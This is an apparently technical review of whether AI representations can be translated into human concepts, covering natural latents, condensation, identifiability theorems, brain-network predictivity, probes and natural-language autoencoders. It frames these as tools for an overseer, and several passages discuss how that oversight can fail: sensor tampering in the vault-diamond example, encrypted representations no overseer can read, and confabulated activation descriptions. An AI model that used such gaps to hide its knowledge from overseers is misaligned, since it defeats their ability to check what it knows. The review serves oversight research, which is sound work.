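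Redundancy is hard to satisfy when a robber can tamper with the observables. Suppose a robber always fools both the camera and the scale, using a film loop and a fake of the right weight. Both observables then show only whether a diamond appears to be there, and the natural latent is this appearance. The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines the appearance, which is what a human simulator reports, but not that it determines whether the diamond is there. For the theorem to cover the diamond itself, Alice would need two observables that each reveal a theft, such as a jeweller's inspection and a later search of the robber's house. Nobody has to carry these out, but Alice and Bob have to agree on how likely each result is.

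Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ always satisfy some equation f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and are independent given that shared value. Take two fair bits that agree 90% of the time. All four combinations can occur, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always match only if both functions are constant, and conditioning on a constant leaves the bits correlated. Approximation doesn't help much here. Using X₁ as the latent leaves someone who sees only X₂ with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, while using a constant leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained.

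### Condensation

A single latent variable describes most data only crudely, because different parts of the data share different information. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) allows a separate latent variable for every group of observables, and gives a collection of latent variables a better score the less of it one has to read to answer a question.

Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the score using the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The score is the total amount of text they fetch, and lower is better. Information that two answers share should go in a notebook with both tags, because otherwise the clerks fetch it twice for a visitor who asks both questions.

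Kirchner gives a small example in *Elementary condensation* (2026). A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, with equal chances. The questions to answer are what the three words are. The table shows how many bits each of four ways of filing the answers uses. Someone who cared only about total storage might choose the last.

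| Filing scheme | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in its own notebook | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic tagged with all three words, plus one bit for each word | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only, word 1 filed whole | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The lowest possible score is the joint entropy of the answers, and only the second scheme reaches it for every question. In Eisenstat's main version, the conditioned score, a notebook can also omit anything contained in a notebook that has all of its tags and more, because a clerk who fetches the first always fetches the second too. For example, a notebook on fluid mechanics can omit material that is already in the one on differential equations. The score is therefore a sum of conditional entropies.

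A condensation is perfect if its conditioned score equals the joint entropy for every set of questions. Any condensation must allow the clerks to rebuild each answer from the notebooks tagged with it. Eisenstat proved that a perfect one must meet two further conditions, and that these are enough:

- Each observable determines every latent tagged with it. The word "cat" alone reveals that the topic is animals.
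- The latents form a Bayes net in which the parents of a latent are those that have all of its tags and more.

### When two condensations match

When two people condense the same data perfectly, their latents match in bundles, though not necessarily one by one. A bundle is a latent together with all the latents above it, meaning those that have all its tags and more. Each bundle in one condensation is a function of the corresponding bundle in the other, and vice versa.

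The word example shows why bundles are necessary. Suppose Alice's bit for word 1 separates "cat or hammer" from "dog or saw", while Bob's separates "cat or saw" from "dog or hammer". Both schemes are perfect. Alice's bit alone gives no information about Bob's, since a word in her "cat or hammer" group is equally likely to be in either of his groups. Once the topic is known, each bit determines the other. An overseer who compared the two bits without the topic would wrongly conclude that Alice and Bob had unrelated concepts.

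If the scores are only close to the minimum, the match is approximate, and some of the information in a bundle may have leaked into neighbouring latents. Eisenstat describes what one can still expect in *Research directions in condensation* (2026), using a property called almost perfect condensation. Among other things, it requires that any large enough set of the observables tagged with a latent nearly determine it. A condensation is well separated if its latents also have sufficiently different sets of tags. Eisenstat sketches three results:

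- If both condensations are well separated, their latents match one to one.
- If only one is, the latents of the other fall into groups, with one group for each latent of the first.
- If neither is, a small set of latents from one still nearly determines each latent of the other.

Two people's concepts for describing a random walk, which goes up or down one step at a time, may have only the loosest kind of match. Alice might describe a long walk by its position at step 500, and Bob by its positions at steps 490 and 510. Bob's two numbers give a fair estimate of Alice's, but neither is her concept. Eisenstat expects a similar problem with pictures, where the shape of a tree and the shape of its branches are too close in scale to separate cleanly. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) shows that a low conditioned score implies that observables nearly determine their latents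 and that the latents depend on each other in the right way. The reverse implication needs a stronger version of the first condition.

Natural latents are a special case of condensation. One can turn a natural latent into a condensation by tagging it with every observable and storing the observables themselves separately, which at most doubles the error. In the other direction, one can take any group of observables and bundle all the latents tagged with at least two of them. The bundle is a mediator, but it may be redundant only in the weaker sense that one can recover it from all the observables but one. For example, if words 1 and 2 share a bit that word 3 lacks, one can't recover the bundle from word 3 alone. The bundle is an ordinary natural latent when nearly all the shared information is common to the whole group. Condensation therefore extends the guarantee to data with many overlapping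 concepts, but both parties have to condense well. Guaranteed Translatability requires less of Bob, whose latent only has to be a mediator.

Perfect condensations don't always exist, even approximately, as Demski points out. One counterexample has two independent fair bits and a third that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Any two of the three bits are independent, so they have nothing in common to put in a shared notebook. If all three are filed separately, a visitor who asks about everything has to read 3 bits, when 2 would be enough. If only the first two are filed, and both are also tagged with the question about the third, that visitor reads only 2 bits, but a visitor who asks only about the third bit has to read 2 instead of 1.

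There is little experimental evidence so far. Kirchner computed scores for features of the small language model GPT-2 as it read the first eight words of children's stories. Features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, scored higher than the directions in which the activations vary most, and both scored higher than random directions. On a task where the shared concept was a choice among 50 words, the directions of greatest variation scored highest. Kirchner didn't test the claim that matters for translation, which is that two sets of features that both score well agree with each other.

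### Networks with identical outputs

Other theorems establish a two-way translation by restricting the form of the model. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied a family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. Such a model turns a text x into a vector f(x), a list of M numbers, and stores a vector g(y) for each possible next token y. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

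Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, gives every token the same probability after every text.

1. In each model, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of tokens a and b is f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).
2. The ratios are the same in both models, so f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)).
3. Choose M pairs of tokens, and write the difference vectors as the columns of two matrices, L and L′. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
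4. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every text.

The requirement that the matrices be invertible is called the diversity condition, and a model needs at least M + 1 possible outputs to meet it. GPT-2 has more than enough outputs, with about 50,000 tokens and far shorter vectors. A classifier with ten labels and vectors of 500 numbers has too few outputs to meet the condition.

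Since A is invertible, it translates both ways without loss. It also converts a reading map for one network into a reading map for the other. If some weighted sum of the entries of f(x) gives a human concept, some weighted sum of the entries of f′(x) gives the same concept. This partly answers the worry that a reading map fitted to one network is useless for another. But the theorem covers only the last layer, and it relates one network to another. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) contrasts it with results that relate a learned representation to the variables that generated the data.

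### Networks with nearly identical outputs

Two separately trained networks never have exactly the same outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that nearly identical outputs don't guarantee similar representations when closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the usual measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is zero when they are the same.

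The construction starts with a model whose label vectors point in different directions. It makes a second model by shuffling these vectors among the labels and moving each input's vector along with the vector of its most probable label. Both models then favour the same label for every input, but they differ in which label comes second. Making the label vectors longer makes both models more confident, so the other labels receive less probability. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The best linear match between their input vectors had an average correlation of no more than 0.001 at every length.

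The proof by Roeder and colleagues fails here because it uses ratios of probabilities, and the ratio between two very improbable labels counts as much as any other. Such labels hardly affect KL divergence. Language models often have many such labels, since only a few next tokens are plausible after most texts.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar shuffle when they trained an image classifier with two-dimensional representations twice. In one network, the images of trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other, between the cars and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and an average correlation of 0.55. This is evidence that equal performance doesn't ensure similar representations. It isn't a natural case of nearly identical outputs, because the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1.

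A stricter distance does give a guarantee. It compares how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, so improbable labels count fully. If two models are within ε of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in each representation vector and a dissimilarity of 1 means no similarity. For vectors with 1,000 entries, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0005. The image classifiers were about 1.55 apart, which is far too much for the bound to be informative even for vectors with two entries. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks ended up closer together by this distance and had more similar representations, so representations may be more similar in practice than the bound guarantees. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) also allows a margin of error in its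 definitions, and reports that the representations of ordinary pretrained models are nearly identifiable in this sense.

### Recovering the world's own variables

If a network recovered the variables that produce its data, people could translate any concept that depends on those variables. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that networks trained with a method called LeJEPA recover these variables in an idealised world. The method trains a network to give similar vectors to two views of the same scene, such as neighbouring video frames, while keeping the overall distribution of the vectors Gaussian, or bell-shaped.

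In their world, the hidden variables are independent and Gaussian, and each has a correlation ρ between one view and the next. Any function of these variables can be split into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, whose correlations between views are ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. With ρ = 0.9, the first three are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any non-linear distortion therefore makes the two views less similar, so the best possible network recovers the hidden variables exactly, up to a rotation or reflection. The error stays small if training comes close to the optimum. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds with independent variables, steady statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee.

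This excludes a hidden variable with only two values, such as whether a switch is on. Recovery also requires different states of the world to produce different observations. If a fake diamond looks exactly like the real one in every frame, no function of the footage can distinguish them.

### Disagreement and computing cost

An overseer can learn most from a model that predicts better than people do, and such a model won't agree with people about every observable. Wentworth and Lorell require Alice and Bob to agree only on the two observables X₁ and X₂. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) describes both theories as starting from agreement that certain variables exist, which is less than agreement on every question about them. However, Guaranteed Translatability does require Alice and Bob to assign matching probabilities to X₁ and X₂.

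One can weaken this requirement, because the proof that a mediator determines anything redundant uses only one set of probabilities, and these can be the model's. Suppose the overseer has one rule for reading "the diamond is inside" off the footage and another for reading it off the scale. If, under the model's probabilities, the two rules almost always agree and the model's latent is a mediator, then the latent nearly determines the answer, whatever probabilities the overseer assigns. But conditional entropy is an average, so the remaining uncertainty could fall on exactly the cases where someone has tampered with a sensor.

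The theorem also doesn't limit how hard the translation is to compute. Since X₁ counts as a mediator, a model that only stored the raw footage would satisfy the conditions, and so would one that stored it in encrypted form. A function from the encrypted footage to "the diamond is inside" exists, but an overseer without the key has no practical way to compute it. Condensation doesn't limit this difficulty either. Demski notes that its score counts only the text the clerks fetch, not the work of following it, so a short notebook could contain a program that takes a million years to produce the answer.

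## Do measured alignments between representations hold in both directions?

The theorems that guarantee a translation assume conditions that real networks and brains only roughly meet, so researchers also measure how well two systems' internal responses match. They show both systems the same images or texts, record the responses and calculate a score. Directional scores measure how well one system's responses predict the other's. Symmetric scores are the same in both directions, so they can't reveal a translation that works only one way. Researchers who compared vision networks with monkey brains in both directions found that the networks' responses predicted the neurons' responses much better than the reverse.

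### Directional and symmetric scores

The usual directional measure is linear regression. A researcher uses some of the images to fit a weighted sum of one system's responses that predicts the response of each neuron or unit in the other system, then tests each sum on the remaining images. The score is the share of variance in each neuron's or unit's responses that the prediction explains, averaged over all the neurons or units predicted.

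Neurons respond slightly differently each time an animal sees the same image. If this noise makes up half of a neuron's variance, even a perfect model can explain only the other half. Researchers therefore show each image many times and correct the model's score for how well the repeats agree.

The best-known symmetric score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kazemian (2025), in *Model-Brain Mapping Methods*, describes as the cosine of the angle between two tables. Each system gets a table K with a row and a column for every image. An entry is the inner product of the system's responses to two images, after subtracting the average response. Reading each table as one long vector gives

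CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K_X, K_Y⟩ / (‖K_X‖ ‖K_Y‖).

Swapping X and Y changes nothing. CKA also never matches a unit in one system with a unit in the other.

Suppose system A has four independent features, x₁ to x₄, each with a variance of 1, and system B has only x₁.

- Predicting B from A explains 100% of the variance.
- Predicting A from B explains all of x₁ and none of the other three features, so the average is 25%.
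- With many images, linear CKA equals the sum of the squared covariances between the systems, divided by the root of the same sum within A and the root of the same sum within B. That is 1/(√4 × √1) = 0.5, in either order.

A system that has x₁ and x₂ also has a CKA of 0.5 with one that has x₁ and x₃, but in this case each explains 50% of the other. A CKA of 0.5 therefore doesn't show whether one system contains the other or whether each has something the other lacks.

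CKA also gives more weight to features that vary more. If x₂, x₃ and x₄ each have a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the CKA between A and B rises to 0.9998, but B still explains only 25% of A when every feature counts equally. So a symmetric score can be nearly perfect even when three of the four features are lost, and one of those three could be the only sign that someone has tampered with the wiring.

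### Predicting a network from a monkey's brain

*Reverse Predictivity*, a 2025 preprint by Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto, introduced a test of the neglected direction, from neurons to network. Forward predictivity is the share of the neurons' variance that a network explains, and reverse predictivity is the share of the network units' variance that the neurons explain. The preprint led to an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026.

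The recordings came from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, a late stage of the visual system that helps recognise objects. An earlier conference abstract by Muzellec and Kar (2025), *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, describes four types of network (AlexNet, Inception-v3, ResNet50v2 and a Vision Transformer) and 288 recording sites in two animals. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the 1,320 main images showed ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, against various backgrounds. Another 300 showed the same objects as outlines, drawings or other artistic variations.

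Networks with high forward predictivity explained about 50% of the neurons' variance, yet often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Predictions between monkeys were symmetric. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) reports 12% reverse predictivity, or how well neurons predict a network's units, for ResNet-50 on a different set of macaque recordings.

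Muzellec and Kar call the units that neurons predict well "common" and those they predict badly "unique". In the conference abstract, the top tenth of units were better than the bottom tenth at predicting how accurately people and monkeys told objects apart, across all 45 pairs of the ten objects. Monkey neurons that another monkey's neurons predicted well had the same advantage. The features that different visual systems share therefore seem to carry much of the information behind these choices. Kar also concludes that networks solve visual tasks partly with strategies that the brain may not use. That is plausible, but a unit that neurons can't predict might also contribute little to the network's own answers. Reverse predictivity alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

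*Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, a summary of a talk by Muzellec, reports that greater model capacity and optimisation for a single task raised forward predictivity but lowered reverse predictivity. In the worked example, adding a fifth feature to A could not make A worse at predicting B, but it would reduce the share of A that B explains from 25% to 20%. The summary also reports that training on several behaviourally meaningful objectives improved predictivity in both directions, so the trade-off can be avoided.

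A low reverse score could also come from recording too few neurons. Researchers can read every unit in a network, but electrodes reach only a tiny part of a brain. Suppose a brain had all four of A's features but the electrodes picked up only x₁. The brain would seem to explain just 25% of A, although it matched A completely. Muzellec and Kar take the symmetry between monkeys as confirmation that the mismatch is real, but symmetry alone is weak evidence because sparse recording in both animals would lower the scores in both directions. High scores between monkeys would be stronger evidence, because if two sparse samples from different animals predict each other well, neither can be missing much of what the animals share.

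The result may also depend on what the animal is doing. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, tested 38 networks against two macaques that either just looked at the images or had to tell the objects apart. Forward predictivity was lower during the task. They describe a drop in both directions in their abstract, but the difference in reverse predictivity reported there is not statistically significant (p = 0.577).

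### Making a network easier to predict

Kostousov and colleagues tried to reduce the asymmetry by changing how a network learns. A network's activations vary more in some directions than in others, and the i-th largest variance falls off roughly as 1/i^α. A larger α means fewer directions hold most of the variance. They trained networks to treat two altered versions of the same picture as similar, and added a penalty when α differed from a chosen target.

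In the networks with the largest α, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29%, and a combined index, the harmonic mean of the forward and reverse scores, rose from about 20% to 31%. These figures imply that forward predictivity fell from about 60% to about 33%. The networks therefore lost almost half of their ability to predict neurons, although Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss as modest.

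Much like CKA, the harmonic mean doesn't show whether one system explains the other better than the reverse. A and B, with scores of 100% and 25%, have a harmonic mean of 40%, the same as two systems that each explain 40% of the other.

A network can become more predictable without becoming any more like a brain. If A replaced x₂, x₃ and x₄ with copies of x₁, B would explain all of A, because A would no longer contain anything B lacked. Something similar may have happened in Kostousov and colleagues' networks, since their variance became concentrated in fewer dimensions as reverse predictivity rose. Kaye and Wong likewise repaired the equivalence between numbers and finite sets by adding an axiom that excluded sets with no counterpart. A model trained like this might be easier for an overseer to translate, but it loses accuracy, and what it loses could include the knowledge the overseer wanted.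 Kostousov and colleagues used one type of network, one layer and one set of recordings, so their experiment doesn't establish how general the trade-off is.

### Treating a model as another animal

No two brains match perfectly, so a reasonable standard for a model is how well brains match each other. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model's internal activations should be indistinguishable from a brain's, within the natural variation between individuals. Applying such a standard requires deciding which kinds of map between systems to allow.

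Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, base their standard for comparing models with brains on mappings between animals. Their inter-animal transform class is the smallest set of functions that maps responses between members of a population as accurately as possible. Since any two animals can be mapped to each other in either direction, a model and an animal should also map to each other in both directions through the same functions.

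To find suitable functions, they first used copies of one network trained from different random starting points. Pairing individual units was too strict and predicted poorly. A flexible seven-layer network predicted well but blurred the differences between layers. Each unit in the copies adds up its inputs, then passes the total through a curved function. The totals in two copies are close to linearly related, while the outputs are less so. The best method therefore undid the curve, applied a linear map and restored the curve. It predicted almost as well as the flexible network and separated the layers better. An approximate version also beat linear regression on recordings from 31 mice. On human brain scans, plain linear regression did best, perhaps because scans are too coarse to show the effect of the curve.

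Thobani and colleagues used human brain scans to compare ordinary vision networks with topographic ones, which are trained so that the layout of their units also meets spatial constraints, as in the visual cortex. All the networks predicted the scans about equally well. In the brain-to-model direction, predicting the networks from the scans revealed large differences, and topographic networks with moderate spatial constraints did best, in agreement with earlier evidence.

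Mapping in both directions is weaker than two-way translation. Thobani and colleagues note that the mapping functions may have no inverses, and that even the best map between two animals may be imperfect. If one animal has features (x₁, x₂) and another has (x₁, x₃), each explains half of the other, but mapping from one to the other and back loses a feature. A model could therefore pass as a typical animal even if some of its features had no counterpart in any animal.

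Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, show a weakness of high forward scores without reversing the direction of prediction. They compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. In almost every visual region, the best networks linearly predicted one person's scans at least as well as another person's scans did. This comparison somewhat favors the networks, because a single person's scans are noisy. When the researchers averaged several people's scans to reduce the noise, the human reference score was substantially higher.

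They then compared each region of one brain with every region of another. Each region has a characteristic pattern of high and low scores that is stable across people. A good model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, should match V1 well and later areas less well. All the networks did worse than human brains on this test. The V-JEPA 2 video models had the highest overall alignment but reproduced the patterns badly in most regions. The worked example suggests one reason. A system with all four features predicts a region that has only x₁ and a region that has only x₃ equally well, so its scores are high everywhere and its pattern matches neither region's.

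In two further studies, models with similar average prediction scores differed in other ways. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, used scans of eight people who viewed the same 515 photographs, and identified the dimensions of each brain's responses that were reproducible across repeated viewings. In some cases, a trained network and one with random weights predicted the responses about equally well but recovered different dimensions. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models also seemed equally good at predicting neurons' responses, but differed when researchers used them to design images that would make a monkey's neurons fire at chosen levels. Designing such an image is closer to writing than to reading, because the researcher starts from the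 response and has to find an image that produces it.

### Neurons are not concepts

None of these studies measures how many of a network's features people could understand. Macaque neurons might fail to predict a unit that responds to printed captions in the corners of photographs, but a person could describe that unit in five words. Neurons might also predict a unit perfectly even though no language has a word for what it represents, since people can't report most of what their visual systems compute. A reverse predictivity of 12% therefore doesn't mean that humans lack concepts for 88% of the network.

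The recordings also come from only one part of the brain, an area involved in image recognition. Judging whether "the diamond is still in the vault" depends on memory and on beliefs about cameras and thieves, which we wouldn't expect that area to hold. Muzellec and Kar's behavioural results are the closest to evidence about concepts, because a person who has to choose between "bear" and "dog" is applying human categories. But the results cover ten familiar kinds of object, and the harder cases for oversight involve categories that people don't have yet.

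### Do networks converge on one representation?

If all capable systems ended up with the same representation, translation between them would be easy in both directions. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed a similar idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks trained on different data, even images and text, come to share a statistical model of the reality behind the data as they become more capable.

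Huh and colleagues tested this by giving images to vision networks and the matching captions to language models. One of their measures counted shared neighbours. For each image, they found the ten other images to which the vision network responded most similarly. They did the same for the captions in the language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision networks, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. They left open whether the gap between this score and 1 was mostly noise or a real difference.

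*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the width and depth of networks had inflated other scores. Width matters because when response vectors have far more entries than there are test items, even random vectors are about equally unlike one another. Two unrelated systems then both produce CKA tables with large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so the tables look alike. Depth matters because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so the best match scores higher by chance.

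The correction shuffles the captions so they no longer match their images, then repeats the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times shows what scores chance alone would produce. Only the part of the real score above the 95th percentile of these chance scores counts, and it is rescaled so that a perfect match still scores 1. For example, if the 95th percentile is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

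Gröger and colleagues repeated the 2024 test with 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairs of models. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Two unrelated systems would share only about 1% of their neighbours by chance (10/1,023), whatever their width, so this measure had little inflation to remove. As the language models became more capable, the models agreed more on which items are close together, but not on how close. Gröger and colleagues suggest a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

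The contrast is hard to interpret because neighbour counts are local and ignore distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) therefore tests relations and distances separately, each at local and global scales.

It is more doubtful that brains are part of the same convergence. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that, on three benchmarks, the match between vision networks and primates levels off, and sometimes worsens, as the networks approach or exceed human accuracy. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) adds that for the last ten years networks have explained only about half of the variance in the responses of high-level visual neurons. Other studies have found a small set of dimensions that brains and many networks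 share. Mineault thinks this is compatible with the limited match, because the methods that detect the shared dimensions mostly register directions with high variance, while a network may also have many directions of its own that each vary only a little. Such directions also explain how a CKA of 0.9998 could occur alongside a reverse score of 25%.

### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher takes the early layers of one network and the late layers of another, trains only a simple layer to connect them, and measures how well the combined network performs. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak found that they could join networks of the same design with little loss of accuracy, even when one had learned from labelled images and the other without labels.

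Stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other, and it tests only the information that the late layers use. Suppose B's early layers, which supply only x₁, are connected to A's late layers. If the task depends only on x₁, the combination works perfectly, although three of A's features are missing. If the task depends on all four features, the combination fails, but connecting A's early layers to B's late layers still provides everything B's late layers can use. Successful stitching is therefore evidence that a translation works for one task, but it is little evidence about features that matter only in rare situations.

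Both regression and stitching need to know which responses belong to the same input. Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris removed this requirement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). An embedding is a vector that represents a whole text, and two embedding models generally use unrelated coordinates. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate between two models from separate collections of embeddings, without a single text that it knows to be in both. It maps each model's vectors into a shared space and out again, and training pushes it towards four goals:

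- A translated vector should be hard to distinguish from the target model's real vectors.
- A vector sent into the shared space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should also return unchanged.
- Texts that were close together before translation should stay close together.

The third goal is a round trip, but a translation can meet it and still be wrong. Imagine that each model places four texts at the corners of a square. There are eight ways to lay one square on the other, by turning it or flipping it over. All eight preserve every distance and return each text to its original corner after a round trip, but seven match some texts wrongly. The method can work only because real collections of text form much less regular shapes.

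For this reason, the more convincing figures compare a translated vector with the one the target model produces for the same text. In the best cases, the cosine similarity was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match, and vec2vec correctly matched every one of more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings. At a cosine of 0.92, about 15% of the translated vector's squared length is still perpendicular to the target model's own vector (1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15). Jha and colleagues also tried to reconstruct emails from translated embeddings. For some pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed information about as many as 80% of the emails, though revealing some information is much easier than restoring the text.

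This is good evidence that some pairs of networks have nearly interchangeable representations of ordinary text. Mineault mentions a similar result in which researchers aligned text and image representations without any paired examples. But a translator between two networks doesn't link either network's representations to human concepts. Like the linear map between networks with identical outputs, it could carry a reading map from one network to the other, but only if that map was right and the translation preserves the features it reads.

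### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that detects a human concept in a network's activations. A researcher trains it on inputs with known labels, such as sentences in the past or present tense. High accuracy on new inputs is evidence for a one-way translation, at least for inputs like those in the test, but not for a translation in the other direction.

A sufficiently flexible probe may learn the concept from its own training instead of finding it in the network. Sutter and colleagues identified the same problem with arbitrary maps. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check that assigns random labels to words and trains the same kind of probe on them. If the probe also learns the random labels well, its success with the real ones is weak evidence about how the network organises language.

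Accurate decoding also does not show that the network uses the concept. Suppose the next video frame in the three-bit vault depends only on what the camera shows, c. A probe can still read the diamond bit d without error, but changing d would not change the predicted frame. Testing for use requires intervening on the network. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as parts of speech from the activations of a language model, BERT, and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy in decoding a property did not indicate how much removing that property hurt the model's predictions.

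An overseer who only wants to know where the diamond is doesn't need the predictor to use d to predict the next frame. But Christiano and colleagues count a fact as something the model knows partly because tracking it improves the model's predictions, and a probe alone can't show that it does. Whether the predictor uses d matters even more to someone who wants to change its behaviour by changing d.

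Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, with no information about the board. Non-linear probes could read whether each square was black, white or empty, while linear ones did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found that linear probes worked well when trained to detect whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The players alternate, so "black" means "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next, and no single weighted sum of the ownership features gives the colour on every turn. Probing for colour rather than ownership had made the network's representation look more complicated than it was.

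Li and colleagues also edited the activations so that their probe read a square differently. The network's predictions mostly changed to moves that would be legal on the edited board, even for boards that no real game could reach. This is evidence that the network uses the information the probe reads. But each edit started from existing activations and left the rest of them largely unchanged, as the put function of a lens does, so it did not require a way to build all the activations from a description of the board.

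## How much survives a round trip between activations and plain language?

A probe tests for one concept that a researcher has already chosen. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a method that instead writes an English description of an activation, then rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The rebuilt activations account for about 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals. But most of the specific details in the descriptions have no support in the model's input text, so a successful round trip is weak evidence that any particular sentence in the description is true.

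### Training two models to translate

An autoencoder is a network that learns to turn its input into a code and then recover the input from the code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a short English text as the code. They make two modified copies of the language model they want to study:

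- The activation verbaliser receives an activation h, in the place where the vector for a word would normally go, and writes a text z that describes it.
- The activation reconstructor (AR) reads z and outputs a new activation, AR(z).

The verbaliser serves as a reading map and the reconstructor as a writing map. Training reduces the average squared error of the round trip,

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where E is the average over many activations and the texts that the verbaliser writes for them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

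1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. In the three-bit vault, a text that gives the diamond bit and the camera bit but omits the wiring bit scores 2/3, because the three bits vary equally and the best guess for the missing one is its average.

The loss does not require the text to be readable. In early experiments without preparation, some verbalisers wrote garbled text even though the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and lists the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

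After the warm start, the system typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Training on the round trip raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models studied. During this training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its initial style. Anthropic also released systems for several open models, and *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports a score of 0.712 for them on new text.

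No system of this kind can return every activation exactly. The descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, and the texts behind the activations can be longer, so there are more possible texts than descriptions. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts almost always produce different activations, so some activations must share a description.

### Checking descriptions against known facts

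Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew something the activation should contain. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. The system for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. These tests show that information survives translation. They don't show that the descriptions reveal anything new, because a model that read the original text would probably do well on all five.

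A good deal of information survives. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, gave a judge model only the description of an activation and asked it to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. The judge was right at least 96% of the time for each of the four released systems they tested. *Models are blind outside the J-space* reports a test that added a concept to the activations of a neutral text. The description named the concept 46% of the time when it was a minor part of the activation, and never when it was absent.

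Specific details survive much less well. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly says that someone is giving a person's real name, but the three names it offers are all wrong. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Zhang and Turner (2026) in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of claims from the four released systems. Some of those claims may still describe the activation correctly, since a model can represent guesses about what comes next, which the text may not support.

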